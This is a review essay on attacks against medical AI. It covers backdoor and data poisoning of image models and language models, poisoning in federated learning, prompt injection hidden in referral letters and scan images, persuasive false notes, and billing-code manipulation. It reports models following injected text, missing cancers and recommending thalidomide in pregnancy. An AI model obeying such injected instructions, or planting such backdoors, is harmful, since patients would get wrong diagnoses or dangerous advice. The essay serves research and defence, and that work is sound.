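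Each visit would be real and correctly billed, so fraud checks might not flag it. A cluster of similar, unusual patients could also look like an outbreak or the effect of a new referral agreement. A single false entry is easier to catch if it conflicts with a laboratory result or a prescription, but typing errors cause such conflicts too.

Insurance claims give an attacker the most control, because the sender writes the whole input. The sender doesn't need the model's parameters, since each payment or refusal gives some information about which codes the insurer accepts. But the insurer keeps the claim and can ask for the supporting record.

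Ordinary shift here comes from new codes and payment rules. When diagnostic codes changed in 2015, honest clinics' claims changed abruptly, and an insurer could have mistaken some of that change for upcoding or overlooked upcoding within it. Comparing clinics under the same new rule would help identify one that behaves differently, but it would miss a practice they had all adopted.

### How a backdoor gets into a model

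When a hospital retrains a model on its past inputs, the effect of an altered scan depends on how the scan is labeled. If the perturbation fooled the old model but not the radiologist who labeled the scan, the new model trains on an altered image with the correct label, which may even make it more robust. If the developers use the old model's output as the label, they train the new model on the old model's error.

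Data poisoning targets this stage deliberately. In a backdoor attack, the attacker adds a pattern, the trigger, to some training examples and gives them the label that the model should later return whenever it meets the trigger. The developers then unknowingly minimise a loss with two parts:

$$\min_{\theta}\;\sum_{(x,y)\in D_c} L\big(f_\theta(x),\,y\big)\;+\sum_{(x,y)\in D_p} L\big(f_\theta(B(x)),\,\eta(y)\big)$$

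Here $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters, $D_c$ for the clean examples and $D_p$ for those the attacker has chosen. $B(x)$ is an image with the trigger added, and $\eta(y)$ is the attacker's label. On the clean examples, the model lowers its loss by recognising the disease. On the poisoned ones, the signs of disease often conflict with the attacker's label, but the trigger always predicts it. The model can therefore lower both parts of the loss by using the trigger when it is present and the signs of disease otherwise.

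A backdoor is therefore a shortcut that an attacker has planted. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) distinguishes corrupted-label attacks, in which the attacker assigns the labels, from clean-label attacks, in which the legitimate developer does. In a clean-label attack, the attacker might put the trigger only on images that really show the target diagnosis, so that the trigger predicts the diagnosis in the training data.

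Nwadike, Miyawaki and colleagues (2021), in *Explainability Matters*, planted a backdoor in a neural network using a public collection of 112,120 chest X-rays. They put a 3×3-pixel black square on 40% of the training images and changed the labels. At the most successful point in training, the network gave the target disease a probability of at least 90% in 99.8% of the triggered images without the disease. On clean images, its best AUROC was 0.851, compared with 0.846 for a network without the backdoor.

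Average performance stays normal because an ordinary test set contains no triggered images. A few triggered images hardly change the average either. The network's best AUROC was 0.852 when one test image in 1,000 had the trigger, but 0.761 when one in ten did.

External validation can expose an accidental shortcut, but it is no better than an ordinary test at finding a backdoor, because another hospital's images also lack the trigger.

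An attacker needs access twice to use most backdoors, first to the training data and later to the input. The trigger can be a physical object. In *BadNets* (2017), researchers stuck a yellow Post-it note on a real stop sign, and their backdoored network identified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence. If the trigger for a hospital's model resembled a common object, such as a marker on an X-ray, it might appear by accident. Staff would then see unexplained errors like those an ordinary shortcut causes.

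Abtahi and colleagues describe a backdoor that would not need the second step. In their scenario, an insider adds about 250 poisoned images to a million, and the resulting model misses early lung cancers in one demographic group. Doctors might attribute the errors to known inequalities in healthcare. But the experiments with artificial triggers are poor evidence for this scenario, because no clean image contains such a trigger and so nothing in the training data contradicts the attacker's label. A demographic group would appear in thousands of clean images with correct labels, which would weaken the effect of the 250 poisoned ones.

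### How many poisoned examples it takes

The studies that Abtahi and colleagues cite do not support their general claim that 100 to 500 poisoned samples can compromise healthcare AI, whatever the size of the dataset. Their source for convolutional networks in medical imaging is a later version of *BadNets*, whose experiments used handwritten digits and traffic signs. It reports success on digits when 10% of the training set, about 6,000 images, was poisoned. Their source for vision transformers dates from 2018, before vision transformers existed.

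The idea that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share comes from research on language models. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained 72 models ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. Their poisoned documents contained a trigger phrase followed by random text. With 250 such documents, models of every size learned to write gibberish after the trigger, although the largest had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Those documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training text. The attack failed with 100 documents.

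This is strong evidence that a bigger dataset doesn't necessarily make poisoned documents less effective. But the documents had nothing to do with medicine, and gibberish is much easier to notice than a subtly wrong dose. Further training on clean text also slowly weakened a second backdoor that made a model switch from English to German.

A much smaller number was enough in one medical experiment, where the attacker had more control. *BAPLe* (Hanif, Shamshad and colleagues, 2024) adapted existing medical image models to new tasks by training only a prompt, a short string of numbers fed to the model along with the name of each possible diagnosis. When 8 of 288 training images of colon tissue slides were poisoned, the model gave the attacker's label to over 90% of test images containing the trigger. The attacker also optimised the prompt together with the trigger, which an insider who can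 only add images to a hospital's archive could not do.

Hanif and colleagues say that accuracy on clean images did not suffer. That is true of most of their tests, but for one model and one collection of chest X-rays, accuracy fell from 58.5% to 47.2%. A hospital that knew what accuracy to expect might have rejected that prompt.

The number of poisoned images an attack needs depends on whether the attacker controls the labels and the training, and on how distinctive the trigger is, so these studies don't give a single number that a hospital could use as a safety limit. None of them measured how many images an insider would need to add to a large medical collection that somebody else labels and uses for training.

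### Poisoned medical text

Poisoning can also work without a trigger. Alber, Yang and colleagues published the best-known medical example in *Nature Medicine* in 2025. They simulated an attack by planting false medical information in a popular training dataset for language models, according to AHRQ PSNet's summary, *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (2025).

Futurism's *Poison the AI Well* reports that researchers generated 150,000 medical articles within 24 hours. In one test, they replaced one million of 100 billion training tokens (words or pieces of words), or 0.001%, with vaccine misinformation. This took 2,000 articles, which cost $5 to generate. The resulting model produced 4.8% more harmful content. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* reports that the model's scores on standard language benchmarks did not change.

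The researchers also built a filter that checks a model's answers against a knowledge graph, a database of established relations between medical concepts. It caught 91.9% of the unsafe answers, and 81.3% of the answers it flagged were unsafe.

The 4.8% increase is modest, but it comes from poisoning a tiny share of the data, and the attacker would not need access to the developer's computers. NYU Langone, the researchers' medical centre, attributes the weakness to the models' reliance on unverified internet text. Unlike a backdoor, this kind of poisoning can affect anyone who asks about the topic, so a developer could find it by testing the model specifically on vaccines, even though general benchmarks did not reveal it.

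The ordinary counterpart is medical misinformation that people publish to persuade other people. After a public controversy about a vaccine, newly collected web text would contain more of it, and a model trained on that text could get worse in the same way. Developers could not tell from the articles alone whether somebody had written them to mislead a model.

An attacker can also tamper with the documents that some language models look up before they answer. *Knowledge Poisoning Attacks on Medical Multi-Modal Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) gives the example of a normal chest X-ray report changed to mention a mildly enlarged heart and slight opacities in the lungs. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026) cites an experiment, not specific to medicine, in which five malicious documents per question succeeded more than 90% of the time. The attack doesn't change the model's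 parameters, so deleting the documents ends it. *Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II* considers prompt injection, in which the retrieved text contains hidden instructions, to be often a more pressing problem for such systems than poisoned training data.

### Models and data from suppliers

A hospital that buys a model relies on developers it doesn't know. *BadNets* describes a customer who pays someone else to train a network, checks its accuracy on private data and accepts it, even though it contains a backdoor. The customer could also download a backdoored network from a public collection. *Exposing Vulnerabilities in Clinical LLMs Through Data Poisoning Attacks* points out that clinical researchers often reuse one another's language models, which makes this a realistic route for an attack in medicine.

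Someone with access to a finished model can corrupt it without poisoning any data. *Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks* reports that changing 1.1% of a language model's parameters was enough to insert false biomedical facts, while its performance on other biomedical tasks held up. The researchers tested this with 1,025 false facts.

A component as small as a prompt can also carry a backdoor. In *BAPLe++*, Khan, Nawaz and colleagues (2026) used poisoned prompts from Hanif and colleagues' method with medical models other than the ones they were made for. The backdoors carried over, but how well depended on the pair of models and on the dataset. An attacker who posts a poisoned prompt online therefore can't count on it working for everyone who downloads it.

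Developers' data can also come from strangers. Some large image collections are lists of web addresses, so whoever later controls an address can replace the picture. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* cites an estimate that poisoning 0.01% of one collection this way, or about 40,000 of its 400 million images, would cost about $60. That collection contains everyday pictures, not medical scans.

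A vendor's ordinary software update that unintentionally makes a model worse for some patients could be hard to tell from a tampered one. Either would reach every customer on the same day, and either could pass the hospital's accuracy test. To tell them apart, the hospital would need the vendor's records of what had changed, but those would be of little use if the person who tampered with the update had also written them.

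### Training across several hospitals

In federated learning, hospitals train a shared model without pooling their patients' data. A central server sends out the current parameters $\theta$, each of $K$ hospitals trains on its own patients and returns a change $\Delta_k$, and the server adds the average:

$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta + \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\Delta_k$$

This helps a poisoner because the other hospitals cannot inspect the poisoned data. Someone who controls a hospital's software can also alter $\Delta_k$ directly, without poisoning any data. With 50 hospitals, averaging divides each contribution by 50, but the poisoner can cancel this by sending a change 50 times as large, unless the server limits its size.

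Servers can limit or discard unusual changes to the model. Abtahi and colleagues cite research in which attackers got around such rules by keeping their changes within the normal range. Staying within that range limits how far an attacker can move the model in one round, so success depends on the number of rounds and how much honest hospitals' changes vary. An insider who can only add false records has less power than someone who controls the software, because the hospital's training computes its change from the false and genuine records together.

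A hospital with a new scanner or an unusual group of patients will also send model updates unlike the others'. The server receives only these updates, so a rule strict enough to exclude poisoned ones may also exclude that hospital's. The shared model would then learn less about the patients for whom it most needs more data.

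## Deliberate and ordinary failures of medical language models

A language model receives both its instructions and its data as text. When a hospital's program asks a model to summarize a referral letter, the program joins the developer's instructions, the doctor's request and the letter into one text, which the model continues. The model may treat a sentence in the letter as a command, whereas an image classifier can only misread a picture. *Cybersecurity of Large Language Models Across the Deployment Life Cycle* defines prompt injection as an input that the model interprets as instructions rather than data.

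Attacks on a medical language model can be easy to write. PGD needs a gradient and some programming, whereas a prompt injection may need only a few sentences of plain English. Text also has no obvious perturbation budget. Edit distance, a common measure, counts the characters that someone adds, removes or replaces, but not how much the meaning changes. Deleting the word "not" from a doctor's note takes only a few edits and can reverse its meaning. Someone could also make many edits to a patient's message to give it a more anxious tone without changing any medical fact.

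Ordinary inputs also vary more, because patients describe the same complaint in very different words. Xian and colleagues argue that as large models take on more uses, natural and adversarial shift become harder to tell apart.

### Harmless changes of wording

In *The Medium is the Message*, Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues (2025) rewrote patients' messages in nine ways that should not affect medical advice. They used 147 health questions from Reddit and 61 cancer cases. A small language model made four of the changes: swapping the patient's gender, removing it, adding uncertain phrases and adding dramatic language. Simple rules made the other five: adding exclamation marks, adding typing errors, adding extra spaces, and putting the text in all lowercase or all capitals. GPT-4, two sizes of Llama 3 and Palmyra-Med, a medical model, then answered each message at least three times. The researchers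 recorded whether each answer told the patient to manage at home, to see a clinician, or to have a test or referral.

Language models can answer the same message differently each time, so the researchers subtracted the variation they found when they repeated the original. After that subtraction, the rewrites changed advice about managing at home in 5.4 to 12.9 percentage points of cases, and dramatic language had the largest effect. Five of the rewrites followed fixed rules and had effects of 5.4 to 7.0 percentage points, so mistakes by the model that wrote the others cannot explain the whole result.

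Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues also compared the answers with doctors' own advice, which they had for 60% to 80% of the cases. After the rewrites, the models wrongly told an extra 1.8% to 5.9% of patients to manage at home. Overall accuracy did not change, so other errors must have become rarer. A hospital that tracked only accuracy would have missed the shift towards too little care. In a separate test on 1,333 exam and dermatology cases, similar changes lowered the models' diagnostic accuracy by 5 to 9 points.

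To test whether people also react to tone, Gourabathina, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *The MedPerturb Dataset*, gave 800 original and rewritten cases to 36 medical students and four models, again including GPT-4 and Llama 3. They concluded that the models were more sensitive than the students to gender and style.

Their measure makes this conclusion doubtful. They used mutual information, which is low when answers change, but also when nearly all the answers are the same to begin with. The models almost never recommended managing at home. Suppose a model recommends it to 2% of patients and gives the same answers after every rewrite. Its mutual information is about 0.10 (using natural logarithms). A student who recommends it to 40% of patients and changes one answer in ten scores about 0.35, and so appears more stable than the model.

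When GPT-4 turned a case into a conversation or a summary, the students recommended fewer tests and more care at home. A model's summary can therefore change a patient's treatment even if a human makes the decision.

### What patients leave out

In most tests, a model receives a complete description of the case, but a patient at home may not know which details matter. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) measured the difference in a randomized study of 1,298 people in Britain. Each participant read one or two of ten medical scenarios, then had to name possible conditions and choose what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Three groups could each consult one model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+). A control group used their usual methods, mostly internet searches or their own knowledge.

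Given the scenarios directly, the models named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time and chose the right action 56.3% of the time. People using the models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in fewer than 44.2%. The control group had 1.76 times the model users' odds of naming a relevant condition and did about equally well at choosing an action.

Information was lost at two points in the conversations. The models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66% to 73% of conversations, probably in part because users had left out symptoms. The first message was incomplete in 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely. Users then often failed to pick out the right suggestion, understandably, since only 34% of the suggested conditions were correct.

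Wording also affected the advice here. Two users described the symptoms of a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a dangerous bleed around the brain, in very similar messages. One was correctly told to seek emergency care, and the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

Simulated patients would have hidden much of the problem. When Bean and colleagues replaced the participants with language models, the results were better and only weakly related to those of real people. The human participants were acting out a scenario, however, and people with real symptoms might describe them differently. The three models tested are also old now. A newer one might ask better questions, which would help when users leave out symptoms but not necessarily when they choose among the model's suggestions.

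### Instructions hidden in letters and images

Suppose a referral letter contains an instruction for any model that reads it to leave out an abnormal test result. The instruction could be in white type on a white page, so the doctor who opens the letter does not see it. A program that extracts the text would still pass the instruction to the model, which might then omit the result from its summary.

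Images can carry instructions as well, because many language models can read words in a picture. In *Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology*, Clusmann, Ferber and colleagues (2025) tested this with images from 18 patients with confirmed cancer, including scans, skin photographs and microscope slides. They asked four models to describe each image, and added an instruction to report no disease. The instruction was in the accompanying text, in the image itself or in the image before it. These are the shares of answers that missed the cancer:

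| Model | No attack | With injection |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 35% | 70% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 17% | 57% |
| GPT-4o | 22% | 89% |
| Reka Core | 41% | 92% |

Even without an attack, the models performed too poorly for a doctor to rely on any of them, and the injection made each one much worse. Faint or tiny writing worked about as well as large, clear writing on GPT-4o and Reka Core. Faint writing was much less effective against the two Claude models. With it, Claude 3 Opus missed only 14% of the cancers, fewer than without an attack, and may have failed to read the words.

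Clusmann and colleagues point out that hospitals often receive scans from outside clinics, on a disc or through a server. Someone at the clinic could add the writing to a scan before it reaches the hospital's security. The attacker would need no knowledge of the model's parameters and much less skill than forging a tumour requires.

### Tests of medical advice

A later study, *Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice* (Lee, Jun and colleagues, 2025), used newer models and more dangerous advice. It simulated conversations between patients and three small commercial models. In 12 scenarios, the attack was designed to make the model recommend an unsuitable treatment, such as an opioid for a headache or, for nausea in pregnancy, thalidomide, which causes severe birth defects. The attack altered the patient's third message. In the more dangerous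 cases, it added made-up studies or guidelines to that message.

The models gave unsafe advice in 102 of 108 conversations (94%) with the attack and in 4 of 108 without it. Under attack, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite each gave the unsafe recommendation in all 36 conversations, and Claude 3 Haiku did so in 30 of 36. In 69% of the attacked conversations, the unsafe advice was still present two turns later.

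The paper reports success in 33 of 36 conversations involving the most dangerous treatments, but its list of scenarios implies 42 of 45. The paper seems to have swapped the counts for the top two levels of harm, though the success rate is above 90% either way.

The researchers then tried the thalidomide scenario five times on each of several larger models. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro recommended the drug every time, and Claude 4.5 Sonnet recommended it four times. None recommended it without the attack. Five trials of one scenario are too few to estimate a precise rate, but they show that these models were not immune to the attack.

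In the test of larger models, malicious code in the patient's browser altered the message on its way to the model. An attacker who can do this has more power than one who hides a sentence in a letter. The code could probably also alter the answer on the patient's screen, and then the attacker would not need to fool the model.

Lee, Jang and Choi (2026), in *MPIB*, compared direct attacks, which put malicious text in the user's question, with indirect attacks, which put it in a document that the model consulted, such as a false guideline update. They tested 13 open models, including versions of Qwen 2.5, Llama 3.1 and MedGemma, and had another language model rate the harm in each answer from 0 to 4.

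Depending on the model, direct attacks led to severe harm (a rating of 3 or 4) in 64% to 99% of cases, and indirect attacks did so in 2% to 64%. Indirect attacks often caused milder harm. With Qwen-2.5-32B, for example, 59% of the answers were rated at least 2, but only 2% were rated 3 or more. Several of the models that did worst had been trained specifically for medicine.

The absolute rates may be too high because Lee, Jang and Choi counted the judge's unreadable verdicts as unsafe, and more than a quarter of its verdicts were unreadable. Some indirect attacks had such low rates that very few of their verdicts could have been unreadable, so many of the unreadable verdicts probably concerned direct attacks and widened the gap between the two types. But *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (2026) also found direct attacks generally more effective in medicine, using models that included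 GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

### Notes that persuade without giving orders

An attacker can mislead the model without giving it an instruction, for example with a false statement that reads like a colleague's opinion. Several researchers also call this prompt injection, but here that term covers only inputs that contain a hidden instruction, so the false statement is called an adversarial input.

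*MedMisBench* (Zhou, Zou and colleagues, 2026) added misleading context to medical questions and tested 11 model configurations. Average accuracy fell from 71.1% to 38.0%, and 51.5% of the attacks succeeded.

In *The Model Knows Better* (October 2026), Sakib, Zhu and Uzuner asked whether a team of models would resist attack better than a single model. To each of 591 questions from the American medical licensing exam, they added a passage arguing for a randomly chosen wrong answer. Two of their eight kinds of passage gave instructions, and six used persuasion, such as a claim that experts had agreed on the answer. A single Qwen3.8-27B model switched to the attacker's answer on 28.7% of the questions it had previously got right, and a single Llama-3.3-70B did so on 52.2%.

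Teams of models did not reliably help. In one system, where several models discuss harder cases, the rates were 26.8% with Qwen and 60.9% with Llama. Another system, where simulated specialists discuss a case until they agree, lowered Qwen's rate to 21.7%. A team can outvote one member's mistake, but here every member received the same false passage. A majority of the Llama team members agreed on a wrong answer in about one record in five without an attack, and in almost two thirds with one.

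The models had enough medical knowledge to reject most of the false passages. Sakib and colleagues took cases in which the attack had worked and asked the same model to check the false passage against the patient's symptoms and test results. It rejected the passage 84% to 89% of the time. The passage influenced the decision mainly when the model read it as part of the record.

Honest mistakes can have a similar effect. *Susceptibility of Large Language Models to User-Driven Factors in Medical Queries* (2025) reports that GPT-4o became less accurate when a user stated a wrong opinion assertively, and recommends more cautious wording. A patient who is sure that the pain is only indigestion could mislead a model without meaning to, and so could a doctor's old misdiagnosis that staff have copied from note to note. An attacker could plant a false note containing exactly the same words. Staff also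 have other reasons to write persuasively, such as getting a claim paid.

### Altered images and written diagnoses

Models that process both images and text are also vulnerable to perturbations like those that fool image classifiers. *When Background Matters* (Ghosh, Baidya and colleagues, April 2026) presents an attack that leaves the diseased part of a scan unchanged. A program outlines the area that matters for the diagnosis and selects ten square patches of background. PGD then alters only those patches to make public image-and-text models represent the scan like a target image built from the text of a wrong diagnosis. The changes are also meant to shift a model's attention (the weight it gives to different parts of the image) from the diseased area to the altered patches.

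The researchers built the attack on four public models and tested its transfer to six others, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each pixel could change by up to 16/255, sixteen times the limit in the tests by Ma and colleagues. Three medical interns, supervised by a senior expert, compared the results with those of two earlier attacks. They looked at 30 images of each type for each attack and gave scores out of five, with higher scores meaning a more successful attack:

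| Attack | Misleading text | Image quality | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| New attack | 3.94 | 3.5 | 3.75 |
| M-Attack | 3.1 | 3.1 | 3.2 |
| FOA-Attack | 3.3 | 1.5 | 2.8 |

The new attack did best on every measure, but the ratings do not support the paper's claim that its changes were imperceptible. On the image scale, 5 meant that the altered image looked the same as the original, and 3 meant that the changes were noticeable but a doctor could still interpret the image. The average rating was 3.5, which is closer to noticeable changes than to none.

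The main results are harder to interpret because they are a language model's ratings of how far each written diagnosis moved in a wrong but plausible direction. A score of 0.5 therefore does not mean that half the diagnoses changed. On chest X-rays, GPT-5 scored 0.46 and InternVL-8B, a much smaller open model, scored 0.73, which suggests that GPT-5 was more resistant.

Some of the numbers reported by Ghosh and colleagues need checking. They write that the best earlier attack scored 0.225 on GPT-5, on a measure that combines misleading text with image quality, but their results include an earlier attack that scored 0.33. They also label two sets of ultrasound scores "predicted", so these may not be measurements.

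### How often answers change, and how often that is harmful

Some of the studies report results that can go roughly on one scale:

| What changed | Effect on answers | Harmful changes |
|---|---|---|
| A patient's wording (Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues) | Advice on home care changed in an extra 5–13% of cases | An extra 2–6% of patients wrongly told to manage at home |
| A false passage in the record (Sakib and colleagues) | 22–61% of correct answers became the attacker's | 27–33% of answers harmful in a separate test with unsafe documents |
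| Hidden instructions with a cancer image (Clusmann and colleagues) | Missed cancers rose by 35–67 percentage points | The same, since every patient had cancer |
| An altered message to a chatbot (Lee, Jun and colleagues) | Unsafe advice in 94% of conversations, against 4% without the attack | The same, since only unsafe advice counted |

On these figures, a deliberate attack changes an answer several times as often as ordinary rewording. Its changes are also more often harmful, because the researchers chose a wrong answer in advance and counted the attack as successful only if the model gave it. Rewording had no such target, but it also led to more cases of wrongly advising home care. Depending on the rewrite, these extra errors equalled between about a quarter and three quarters of all the extra changes in that advice. This comparison is rough because doctors had supplied the right answer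 for only some of the cases.

This table can exaggerate the difference. The wording study used models from the time of GPT-4, and none of the four studies tested the same model with both harmless rewording and an attack. Newer models may also do better. When Sakib and colleagues ran Qwen3.8-27B on the indirect attacks from *MPIB*, 29% of its answers scored at least 2 for harm, compared with 53% to 92% for the older models in the original test. Some of that improvement may come from using a different judge.

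Performance can also drop sharply without an attacker. The models alone correctly named a condition in 94.9% of cases, but real users working with them did so in less than 34.5%, a bigger drop than most of the attacks caused. The models are only partly responsible, because people often overlooked a correct suggestion.

The attack rates also apply only when the malicious text has already reached the model. Lee, Jang and Choi gave the model at least one poisoned document in every indirect test. A real attacker would first have to get the document into the hospital's collection, and the system would then have to select it for the right patient. Unusual wording requires neither step, because it reaches a chatbot whenever a patient writes that way.

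## Who gains from manipulating a clinical model

An attack that works in a laboratory is a practical risk only if somebody gains from it and has no easier way to get the same result. At least six groups could gain from a wrong output, and most have an easier method that requires no knowledge of the model.

| Who | Output they want | Gain | Legal risk | Cheaper alternative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospitals and doctors seeking payment | Approval, or a higher payment | Revenue | Repayment, fines or prison if the claim is false | Choosing codes that pay more |
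| Insurers | Refusal or a lower payment, but in some plans a sicker-looking member | Lower costs, or more government money | Lawsuits and settlements | Changing their own rules |
| Companies testing a drug | Improvement after treatment | Approval of the product | Prosecution for misleading a regulator | Selecting favourable images |
| Doctors acting for a patient | Approval | Treatment for the patient | Real if they record something false | An appeal, or a different true code |
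| Patients | Urgent, or eligible | Faster care or a particular drug | Usually low | Exaggerating or leaving out symptoms |
| Extortionists | A dangerous error, or a believable threat of one | Ransom | Severe, if police can reach them | Locking the hospital's files |

### Billing as a precursor

When Finlayson and colleagues wrote in *Science* in 2019, they knew of no sophisticated attack on a model in medical use. They argued that the motive already existed, because doctors and hospitals had long shaped their records to influence what insurers pay. Upcoding was widespread, and some doctors exaggerated how long patients were under anaesthesia to earn more. More subtly, the Endocrine Society advised leaving out the code for metabolic syndrome, which could have the same result as upcoding without overt fraud.

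Doctors mostly find such combinations by trial and error. In the *FAQ on Medical Adversarial Attacks Policy Paper*, Finlayson wrote that clinicians get little explanation when an insurer refuses a claim, and that several codes often fit the same procedure. Hospitals spend up to $99,000 per physician per year on billing. The *Science* article predicted that software could automate the search for the codes that pay most or are least likely to be refused.

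Courts can punish blatant medical fraud severely. The 2018 preprint by Finlayson and colleagues mentions a Florida dermatologist who was sentenced to 22 years in prison after performing more than 3,000 unnecessary procedures. Choosing among accurate billing codes carries much less risk.

### The rise in recorded sepsis

Medicare, the American public insurance programme for older people, pays for a hospital stay according to the group the patient's diagnoses fall into. In the 2000s it introduced new codes for sepsis and a new set of groups that took severity into account. The supplement to the 2021 letter by Finlayson and colleagues cites a study of the years 2000 to 2010 in which, almost immediately after these changes, recorded cases of non-severe sepsis doubled, severe sepsis rose 2.8-fold and sepsis on admission rose 3.8-fold. The reported death rate among these patients fell.

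Such a sudden jump must come mostly from a change in recording. The lower death rate suggests that many of the newly coded patients were less ill than those coded earlier, but it can't show whether hospitals had begun to exaggerate or had previously failed to record real cases.

The 2021 letter classes this as dataset shift, which is right for a model that learns to recognise sepsis from hospital codes. The same measurements now led to a sepsis code more often, so $P(Y \mid X)$ had changed, and nobody had meant to mislead the model. But if attacks are defined by intent, and a hospital added the code to get a higher payment from an insurer's algorithm, the code was also an adversarial input to that algorithm. The same incentive can therefore cause dataset shift for one model and an attack on another, sometimes through a single code.

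The frequency of diagnostic codes can also change suddenly without any new incentive. The supplement cites an analysis of insurance claims from more than 18 million adults around the 2015 change of coding system. The frequency of one in six diagnostic categories immediately rose or fell by more than 20%.

### Software that writes notes and suggests codes

Providers can now use an AI scribe, which listens to a visit and drafts the doctor's note, and a coding tool, which searches the record for diagnoses and services to bill. GAO's *AI for Medical Notes and Coding* (2026), a briefing by the audit agency of the US Congress, cites a survey in which the share of clinicians using AI for either task rose from 21% in 2024 to 28% in 2026. Vendors promote these tools as a way to reduce paperwork and increase revenue. *Ambient AI scribes and the coding arms race* (Dai, Kvedar and Polsky, 2025) quotes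 a vendor's claim, in a funding announcement, that its platform "drives revenue-cycle performance".

The best-controlled estimate of AI scribes' effect on billing is small. *Ambient Artificial Intelligence Scribes and Physician Financial Productivity* (Holmgren, Fenton and colleagues, 2026) compared 698 doctors at the University of California San Francisco who adopted a scribe with 867 who did not, before and after adoption. It measured billing in relative value units, the points Medicare uses to price a doctor's work. Adopters gained 1.81 units a week, worth $3,044 a year per doctor, and insurers did not refuse more of their claims. Adopters also had 0.80 more visits a week, which may explain much of the gain, since billing per visit rose by only 0.04 units, or about $1.30. Doctors chose whether to use a scribe, so some of the difference may reflect how adopters differed from other doctors.

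Larger figures come from organisations with a stake in the answer. Dai and colleagues report that billed work rose by 11% at Riverside Health in Virginia, but that figure comes from the scribe's vendor. On the insurers' side, Wennberg, Fressin and colleagues (2026) analysed hospital claims for Blue Cross and Blue Shield plans in *Rising Coding Intensity and Its Impact on Health Care Affordability*. At hospitals they selected because coding of anaemia from blood loss after childbirth had risen by more than 30%, the share of maternity admissions with the code rose from 4.0% to 12.3% between 2022 and 2025. Transfusions, a common treatment, rose only from 0.8% to 1.2%. They estimate that the extra coding in maternity care cost $22 million.

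The transfusion figures are weak evidence of false coding. At the other hospitals, about 8% of admissions had the anaemia code and 1.1% had a transfusion, so most women with the diagnosis don't get a transfusion. The hospitals with fast growth had also started well below the others, so some of the rise may have been catching up. An insurer's audit gives stronger evidence. At one hospital system, the code had gone from 2.9% to 23.5% of maternity admissions, and less than 20% of the cases checked met the clinical criteria. However, that system was an extreme case, and the insurer was paying the bills.

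HFMA (2026), an association of healthcare finance managers, reported the same data company's estimate that AI-enabled coding had added $2.3 billion to spending over three years. But the hospital analysis grouped hospitals by how fast their coding had grown, not by whether they used AI, so it shows only that the increase coincided with the spread of these tools.

Trilliant Health's *Increased Outpatient Coding Intensity Following Hospital Adoption of AI-Enabled Scribing* followed six health systems from 2018 to 2024. At one of them, the share of new-patient visits billed at the two highest levels rose from 60.5% to 80.0%. All six had adopted scribes, so there was no comparison group, and a 2021 change in the rules for choosing a level could also have contributed to the rise. Trilliant Health thinks fraud is unlikely because it would take some kind of conspiracy among unrelated hospitals or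 their suppliers, but hospitals that face the same payment rules can respond in the same way without talking to each other.

People in the industry seem more certain than the data justify. According to Advisory Board (2026), the director of a health technology institute said that investors, insurers and providers all privately agreed that scribes were increasing coding intensity. The increase could still reflect more accurate billing, since busy doctors often leave out long-standing conditions. Trilliant Health points out that a scribe creates a record of the visit that an insurer could use to check the claim. But GAO warns that some tools may not keep the recording or transcript.

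Using software to find every diagnosis a record supports is not an adversarial attack. Another use that Trilliant Health describes, listing a visit's codes in the order that brings the highest payment, is harder to classify. If a vendor also trained such software on records of which claims insurers had paid and refused, the software would be searching for inputs that change the insurer's output, much as the 2019 article predicted.

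### Insurers and Medicare's reviewers

An insurer has little reason to attack a model it owns, because it can change the rules. In October 2025, Cigna began automatically lowering many claims for the two highest visit levels by one level unless the documentation clearly supported the higher one. The American Hospital Association, which represents the hospitals that lose the money, complains in *Artificial Intelligence and Coding Intensity* (2026) that insurers often make such cuts without reading the record and then often reverse them on appeal. Dai and colleagues expect an arms race in which insurers respond to fuller notes with stricter audits and lower rates. Clinics without the new tools could then be paid less than before.

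Some insurers also want the opposite output. In Medicare Advantage, the government pays private plans more for members with more serious recorded diagnoses. A plan therefore gains if the government's formula rates a member as sick while the algorithm that reviews the hospital's bill rates the same member as healthy. The hospital association cites an official 2025 estimate that upcoding had contributed to $40 billion in overpayments to these plans. One plan operator, Kaiser Permanente, agreed to pay $556 million to resolve allegations of fraudulent coding.

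Traditional Medicare rarely asked doctors to get approval in advance until January 2026, when it began a trial called WISeR in six states. Private companies now review requests for more than a dozen procedures, and Medicare invited them to use AI. Hanson explains in *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings* that these companies earn a share of the money Medicare saves when a request does not lead to a paid claim. This gives the companies that run the software a motive to refuse requests. To limit this, a clinician must review every refusal, and a company loses its payment for a case if the patient wins on appeal.

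The agency's letters show early problems. In New Jersey, 459 cases were waiting for a decision letter, some for 23 days, although the company was supposed to decide within three. The agency told the Washington contractor that its "denial patterns" raised questions. Companies that replied mostly blamed a rushed start. The letters cover only the first three months and do not establish that patients lost necessary care. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, obtained the letters by suing the government. Its account, *New Records Reveal Problems with Medicare’s AI Prior Authorization Experiment* (Cohen, 2026), is harsher and describes widespread delays and refusals and reports of harm. In *Examining the Potential Impact of Medicare’s New WISeR Model*, KFF predicted a modest effect in the first year because the procedures make up a small share of Medicare's spending.

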